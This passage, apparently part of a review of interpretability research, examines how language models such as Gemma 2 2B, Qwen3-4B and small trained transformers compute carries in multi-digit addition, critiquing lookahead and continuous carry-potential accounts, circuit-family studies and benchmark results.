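Baeumel and colleagues also predicted how often the rule should get the first digit right on ordinary sums of two numbers. A column sum can take 19 values, from 0 to 18. The rule is certain for 18 of them and right half the time for the other, which gives

$$\frac{18 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{19} = 97.4\%$$

Gemma 7B scored 97.12% without a solved example in the prompt and 98.04% with one. Mistral 7B scored 94.60% and 97.46%. Baeumel and colleagues say this close match supports the rule.

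The calculation assumes that all 19 column sums are equally likely, but only one of the 100 possible digit pairs adds up to 18, while ten add up to 9. If digits are evenly distributed, the carry is undecided in 10% of sums, and guessing at random in those cases gives 95% accuracy overall. Assuming no carry in those cases is slightly better, at 95.5%, because 55 of the 100 pairs of units digits don't produce a carry.

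The sums in the experiment weren't quite evenly distributed, because the operands ranged from 100 to 899 and the results had to stay below 1,000. If every pair of numbers within these limits was equally likely, the coin flip would give 94.9% and the assumption of no carry 96.1%, which is the highest score possible for any rule that ignores the units. Gemma 7B scored above 96.1% with and without the solved example, and Mistral 7B did so with the example.

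The two difficult sets of sums provide stronger evidence. The tens digits add up to 9 in both sets, but the units overflow only in the first. A model that ignored the units and guessed "carry" 60% of the time would get 60% of the first set right and 40% of the second. Whatever its guessing rate, the two scores would add up to about 100%, provided the other digits were similar in both sets. Gemma's scores add up to 167% and Mistral's to 148%. Both models must therefore use information about the units when they write the first digit, although they use it unreliably.

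The experiments with more than two numbers don't show that the strict version of the rule is right. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and more column sums are compatible with two different carries. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for example, the tens add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. Baeumel and colleagues found that accuracy on the first digit falls with each additional number, roughly as their rule predicts. But a model that looked further ahead imprecisely would also do worse as numbers were added, since more of its sums would be close to the point where the carry changes.

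### The carry as a continuous quantity

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, describe such a model. They studied Qwen3-4B, an open model that also writes numbers digit by digit, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. In their account, the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and then rounds it down to get the carry. If $t_1, t_2, \dots$ are the column sums to the right of the current digit, starting with the nearest, the carry potential is

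$$\Phi = \frac{t_1}{10} + \frac{t_2}{100} + \frac{t_3}{1000} + \dots$$

and the correct carry is the whole-number part of $\Phi$. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, the potential is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, comfortably between 1 and 2. For 147 + 255 it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, just above the threshold for a carry, and for 147 + 252 it is 0.99, just below. The lookahead rule keeps only the first term of this sum.

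Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate of $\Phi$ contains random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. An error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the probability of an error is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term covers missed carries and the second covers carries that shouldn't be there. The error rate should therefore be high near whole numbers and low halfway between them. The errors of Qwen3-4B followed this pattern, and the best fit had a noise level of about 0.05 ($R^2 = 0.80$). At that level, the formula gives a 34% chance of missing the carry in 147 + 255 and practically no chance of missing it in 147 + 293.

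The noise grew to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3 4B, with a noise level of about 0.07.

This account could also explain why Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B do better than a coin flip when the tens add up to 9. With evenly distributed digits and noise of 0.05, a model would get the first digit right in about 69% of such sums when the units overflow and 76% when they don't. The measured scores ranged from 71% to 86%. The comparison is loose, because the noise level comes from a different model and longer sums, and Wen and colleagues found that the first and last digits of an answer don't follow the usual error pattern. Researchers could test the two accounts against each other with sums such as 147 + 253 and 149 + 259. According to the lookahead rule, these are equally difficult, because the tens add up to 9 in both. Under this account,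 their carry potentials are 1.00 and 1.08, so a model with noise of 0.05 would miss the carry 50% of the time in the first sum and 5% in the second.

A one-digit lookahead would also produce errors near whole numbers, since the undecided column sums for three numbers are 8, 9, 18 and 19, so the error curve alone doesn't show that the model stores a continuous carry. Wen and colleagues therefore looked at the activations in the last layer, just before the model writes its fifth digit. They form ten clusters, one for each digit the model writes, and each cluster contains separate groups for different carries. Additions whose column sums end in the same digit lie along a path through neighbouring clusters. For a column sum of 3, for example, the path runs from the digit 3 through 4 to 5 as the carry rises from 0 to 2. Position along the path follows $\Phi$, and most of the errors lie between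 clusters.

To test whether this direction affects the answer, they moved activations along the line from the centre of "4 with a carry of 1" to the centre of "5 with a carry of 2". They report four examples:

| Carry potential | Digit written | Correct digit | Shift needed to change the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | about +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 5 | 4 | about −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 4 | 5 | about +0.3 |
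| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | about −0.5 |

The two wrong answers, which have potentials close to 2, needed smaller shifts than the correct answers. That fits the account, but a last-layer shift from typical "4" activations towards typical "5" activations should favour a 5 whether or not it represents a carry. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the model chooses the final digit than of how it computes the carry.

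Wen and colleagues also tried to correct the model's errors using its own activations. They trained one small network to read the last digit of the column sum and another to read the carry potential. If the digit the model was about to write didn't fit these two readings, they replaced it with the digit that did, allowing for an error of 0.1 in the potential. The share of correct digits rose from 86.3% to 89.6%. The method fixed 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the correct ones unchanged. A network trained to read the correct digit directly did almost as well, reaching 89.1%, so the improvement isn't strong evidence for this decomposition.

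In a variation on the experiment, Wen and colleagues supplied the true carry and read only the column sum from the activations, and accuracy rose to 96.0%. When they supplied the true column sum and read only the carry, accuracy reached 90.5%. Qwen3-4B therefore appears to add the digits in a column reliably and to lose accuracy mainly on the carry. Of its errors on the fifth digit, 93% were off by exactly one.

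They did not locate the circuit that computes the carry potential, which they name as a limitation. Their best clue is that the column sum and the carry both become much easier to read at layer 24 of 36, and that the carry is clearest in the outputs of the attention layers. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a few attention heads in the middle layers control the carry, each handling carries of a different length.

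### Small transformers trained only on arithmetic

Transformers can learn to handle long carries almost perfectly. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small models from scratch, most with two or three layers, on addition, subtraction or both. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes per million questions, and all the accurate models that could add had the same basic circuit.

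These models sort each pair of digits into three classes. A sum of 8 or less produces no carry, a sum of 10 or more produces one, and a sum of 9 is uncertain. An uncertain column produces a carry only if the column to its right does, and that column may also be uncertain and depend on the next. In 147 + 255, the tens are uncertain and pass on the carry from the units. The same procedure works for 555555555 + 444444448, where eight uncertain columns in a row depend on the units.

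Quirke and colleagues tested this account with activation patching on four of the models. When they changed only the carry that decides an uncertain column, only the answer digit that depends on that carry changed. Several heads deliver this carry, and no single head is necessary. By contrast, an earlier one-layer model answered 555 + 446 with 901 instead of 1001, the mistake that looking ahead only one digit would cause.

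A model can also store an explicit carry as an angle on a ring, instead of as one of three classes. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) found this in a small transformer they trained to multiply four-digit numbers, where the carry can be as large as 30. For one of the middle digits, replacing the activation at a single position made the model answer as if the carry were different in up to 84% of cases.

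Quirke and colleagues don't claim that large language models work like their small ones, which were trained very differently. Long carries are rare in random sums, so they altered 60% of the training examples to include more of the difficult cases. A model that learns arithmetic from general text probably sees few of them. The amount of training may also matter. Wen and colleagues examined two of the small models, one of which was not fully trained. That model made errors near whole-number carry potentials, as Qwen3-4B does. Its activations also formed continuous bridges between the digits, while those of the fully trained model fell into more isolated clusters.

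## What has been measured inside Gemma 2 2B

Sun, Sun and Shepard published the first attempt to explain addition in Gemma 2 2B, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, in December 2024. They asked whether the model adds long numbers in the same way as short ones. They divided addition problems into 64 classes by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and sampled 1,000 problems from each class. Every prompt began with two solved examples from the same class.

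Gemma's accuracy fell as the operands got longer, though more slowly when one of them had a single digit. Accuracy was also higher when the longer operand came first. Based on these patterns, Sun and colleagues proposed three groups of problems, which they call symmetric, boundary and interior.

To see whether the groups also differ inside the model, they patched the output of each attention head from one problem into another of the same class. A head scored highly if this made the answer to the first problem more likely. Classes in the same group generally had similar scores across the model's 208 heads, while the groups differed from one another. In the table, "12.2" means head 2 in layer 12, with both counted from zero:

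| Group | Operands | Most influential heads |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | equally long | mostly in layers 14–17, with others around layers 5 and 8; 12.2, 12.4 and 17.7 stand out |
| Boundary | one has a single digit | in early and late layers; 5.5, 5.6, 14.3 and 14.7 stand out when the first operand is longer |
| Interior | all other lengths | spread through the model, including many heads from the other groups |

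Head 0.0 and head 7 of the last layer mattered in every class. Sun and colleagues suggest these two heads identify the task and write the answer. But patching between two additions can't detect a head that only recognises the task, so head 0.0's high score means its output depends on the particular numbers. Sun and colleagues also suggest the model has memorised one-digit sums and reuses the circuit for them in longer sums, but they didn't test this.

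Sun and colleagues patched only attention heads because they assumed that the heads do the algorithmic work and the MLP layers store facts. In the other models that researchers have studied, attention heads mostly deliver the operands and MLP layers do most of the calculation. If Gemma works the same way, the study compared how it collects the digits but not how it adds them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm behind each group has yet to be worked out.

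### Five families of circuits

The first author's next paper included the MLP layers. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, used the same 64 classes, with three solved examples per prompt, and scored the connections between components. Gemma 2 2B has more than 79,000 of these. The score of a connection $e$ is the average damage from disrupting it:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),\,y) - L(M(x),\,y)\right]$$

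Here $M$ is the intact model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with the signal along $e$ replaced by the signal from another problem in the class, and $L$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved. The measure adds up the effects on all the answer's digits, and the model always receives the correct earlier digits. Testing every connection separately would take too long, so Sun estimated the scores from gradients.

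Sun then ranked the connections in each class and calculated the rank correlation between classes, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. With a threshold of 0.6, the classes form roughly five families: operands of equal length, lengths that differ by one, a longer first operand, a longer second operand, and a second operand with a single digit. The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, and as the threshold approaches 1 every class ends up on its own. However, the five families also look well separated on a map that Sun drew without a threshold. Sun concludes that all additions share some important components.

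Gemma got about 95% of one-digit sums right. For longer numbers, swapping the lengths of the operands sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20%. Sun argues that a model that had fully learned $a+b=b+a$ would use the same circuit for both orders and be equally accurate on them.

Within a family, accuracy declines smoothly. Sun suggests that the model builds longer sums out of one-digit sums, so that their errors compound, and fits the curve

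$$y = b - c\,(0.95)^{ax}$$

where $y$ is the accuracy, $x$ is the total number of digits, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are free parameters. The fit is very good ($R^2 > 0.99$), both for operands of equal length and for a second operand with one digit. But it doesn't show that 95% accuracy on one-digit sums explains the decline. Since $a$ is free, replacing 0.95 with 0.5 would give exactly the same curve with a smaller $a$. Each curve also has three free parameters for only eight operand lengths.

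### Do different components mean different algorithms?

Sun and colleagues concluded that Gemma 2 2B switches algorithms as the operands change. Sun's later paper acknowledges that two different circuits can carry out the same procedure, but still treats this duplication as a flaw because learning theory suggests that models with fewer redundant mechanisms generalise better. That may be a good reason to compare circuits, but it does not establish whether Gemma has one method of addition or several.

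A simpler explanation for the families is that the digits change position. In "147+25=", the units digits are one and four tokens before the equals sign. In "25+147=", they are one and five tokens before it. If some attention heads find digits by their distance from the equals sign, the model needs different heads for the two prompts even if it adds the digits in the same way.

The model also has to match digits that are in the same column. When the operands are equally long, their first digits are in the same column. In 147 + 25, the 2 belongs with the 4, and the model can't determine a digit's column until it has processed the digits that follow. A single method of addition with different ways of lining up the operands would produce families based on the difference in length, as most of Sun's families are. It could also explain why accuracy drops steeply from sums of two six-digit numbers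 to sums of a six-digit and a seven-digit number. The abstract of the 2024 paper gives four-digit and eight-digit addition as its example of a change in algorithm, but the two belong to the same symmetric group if both operands have the stated length.

The scoring could separate the families further. In 48,315,627 + 25 = 48,315,652, the first six digits of the answer match those of the first operand. Because the score adds up the effects on all digits, components that copy digits will rank highly for this sum and much lower for a sum of two eight-digit numbers. A person using the schoolbook method for both sums would also copy more digits in the first.

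A correlation of 0.6 is also hard to interpret. The calculation weights all 79,000 connections equally, but Sun's compact circuits each contain only the top 200, or about 0.25%. Many of the others probably have tiny effects, and their order may be mostly noise. Comparing two random samples from the same class would show how much the rankings vary by chance, but Sun doesn't report this comparison for addition.

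The gaps in accuracy are firmer evidence that Gemma treats $a+b$ and $b+a$ differently, but they could come from either lining up the digits or adding them. Researchers could test this by padding the shorter number with zeros, as in "147+025=". If padding removed the differences between the circuits, those differences would come from the alignment.

### The search for a carry

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, tested Gemma 2 2B for one part of the schoolbook method. The problems use one- or two-digit numbers. Four of the six prompt templates ask the question in English, as in "The sum of 27 and 64 is:", and the other two use a plus sign. Without solved examples, Gemma got 65% of the additions and 43% of the subtractions right, compared with 96% and 88% for Llama 3.1 8B. The 65% may understate how well Gemma adds, because the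 model could write only as many tokens as the correct answer has digits. A reply that began with a word would count as wrong.

One part of the benchmark covers circuits, but its arithmetic task excludes Gemma because the model splits numbers into digits. Gemma's addition results come from the other part, which tests whether methods can find a given variable in a model's activations. For addition, that variable is the carry in a simple model of schoolbook addition.

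The sum 17 + 25 = 42 has a carry, and 30 + 47 = 77 doesn't. If some part of Gemma's activation represents the carry, copying that part from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues tried this in the residual stream at every layer, at the last token of the prompt and at the last digit of the second operand. They used only sums that the model normally gets right, and counted how often the swap produced exactly the predicted answer.

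They compared five ways of choosing the part to copy. The simplest was to copy the whole vector. In three others, a training procedure selected individual entries of the vector, principal components or SAE features. The last method learned new directions, using the predictions of the carry model as its target. The table gives the average over all layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| What the swap copied | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
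|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 29% (35%) | 35% (45%) |
| Selected entries | 33% (43%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected principal components | 32% (44%) | 37% (56%) |
| Selected SAE features | 32% (44%) | 38% (55%) |
| Learned directions | 31% (35%) | 54% (65%) |

Mueller and colleagues describe the results for Gemma as no better than chance. A swap with no effect would score about 25%, because half of the pairs were random, and in about half of those the two sums have the same carry, so the answer shouldn't change. In the other half of the pairs, the carry always differs. Gemma's best scores are well above 25%, but that doesn't mean the swaps moved a carry.

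Mueller and colleagues explain why in a warning about Llama. Some of their pairs differ in the carry but have the same tens digits in the operands, such as 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. Copying either the carry or the answer's tens digit from the second sum into the first should change 92 to 82. Swaps in Llama's middle layers seemed to work on such pairs but failed on random ones, where the two kinds of copying can give different answers. For example, when copying from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25, the carry changes the answer from 42 to 32, while the tens digit changes it to 72. They concluded that they had probably found the answer's tens digit rather than the carry. The same could be true of Gemma's best layers, because for a two-digit answer the model writes the tens digit right after the last token of the prompt.

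Gemma may have no separate carry. A model that works out the rough size and the last digit of a sum separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, wouldn't need one. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the carry could have a non-linear form that their methods can't isolate. The methods do work on Gemma in other tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, where the learned directions captured the position of the correct option with 93% accuracy in the best layer.

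Across the benchmark, SAE features generally did no better than the raw entries of the vector, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons. The two methods nearly tied on addition, but this is weak evidence about SAEs because neither method clearly found the carry. The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence. In Gemma's best layer, the raw entries captured the position of the correct option with 84% accuracy, compared with 65% for the Gemma Scope SAE features.

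### Numerals and number words

Sun treated each MLP layer as a single component. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, September 2026) examined the individual units inside these layers. The study compared problems in numerals, such as "44 + 22 =", with the same problems in English, Spanish and Italian words. It tested 13 models, including Gemma 2 2B, on 2,000 additions and subtractions with two or three operands.

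For each problem, they made a version with the signs reversed, such as 44 − 22. They then estimated how much each MLP unit at the prompt's last token contributes to the model's preference for its answer to the original problem over its answer to the reversed one. The circuit for each format is the 1% of units with the highest average estimated contribution.

Across the 13 models, the circuits for numerals and English have an average overlap of 0.145, which is the number of shared units divided by the number in either circuit. Each circuit therefore shares about 25% of its units with the other, whereas two random selections would share about 1%. The numeral circuit shares about 14% with the Spanish circuit and 13% with the Italian one. Accuracy follows the same order, with medians of 87.4% for numerals, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. These percentages describe the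 models as a group, but English had the largest overlap and Italian the smallest in every model, including Gemma 2 2B.

The numeric circuit's contribution also helps predict which problems a model solves. In 12 of the 13 models, the circuit contributed significantly more to the English problems the model got right than to those it got wrong. De Varda and colleagues confirmed the general pattern by patching the units directly.

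The choice of prompts limits what can be learned about addition from these circuits. A unit that only distinguishes plus from minus can score highly even if it does no adding. A unit that represents the 44 the same way in both versions scores zero, even though addition may depend on it. The study also leaves out the positions after the prompt, where Gemma produces every digit of the answer after the first. De Varda and colleagues state that they don't link the units to algorithms, so their results can show whether two formats use the same units but not what those units compute.

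### Tracing a single sum

Tools for studying what the parts of Gemma 2 2B compute have been freely available since May 2025. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that produces attribution graphs like those for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For Gemma 2 2B, the library can use either the Gemma Scope transcoders or two sets of cross-layer transcoders. Users can also change the features in a graph to test what it shows. The website Neuronpedia offers the same functions without programming.

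Hanna and colleagues demonstrated the library on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Gemma's probability for the answer, "Austin", is 44%, and the graph shows features for Texas between "Dallas" and that answer. They suppressed these features and activated those for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The most likely answer became "Sacramento", at 30%, while "Austin" fell to 9%. Researchers could test a feature for "units column overflows" in the same way, by activating it in a sum without a carry.

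Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) invited others to look for more circuits, but there seems to be no published attribution graph or feature study of addition in Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia lists individual features that look relevant, such as a transcoder feature in the last layer that a language model labelled "arithmetic problems and their components". The label describes the kind of text that activates the feature, but not what the feature contributes to a calculation.

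An attribution graph explains the choice of one token, so explaining how Gemma writes 402 after "147+255=" would take three graphs, one for each digit. The graphs don't explain where the attention heads attend, so they couldn't show how a head picked out the 7 from the other digits. That step may vary with the length of the operands.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add two further warnings in a review by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A graph traces the calculation of one sum, so finding a general method requires comparing many graphs. Transcoders can also "shatter" a geometric structure into separate features. If Gemma stores numbers on circles, its graphs might show only lookup-table features, one for each combination of digits.

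A case study in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* shows one way to connect transcoder features to such a structure. It starts from the 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that write the sum onto circles, and finds 87 transcoder features that write into the same part of the residual stream. Removing these features cut accuracy on addition to 30.6%, nearly as large a drop as removing the 28 neurons caused. To repeat this in Gemma 2 2B, researchers would first have to find the part of its residual stream that controls the sum.
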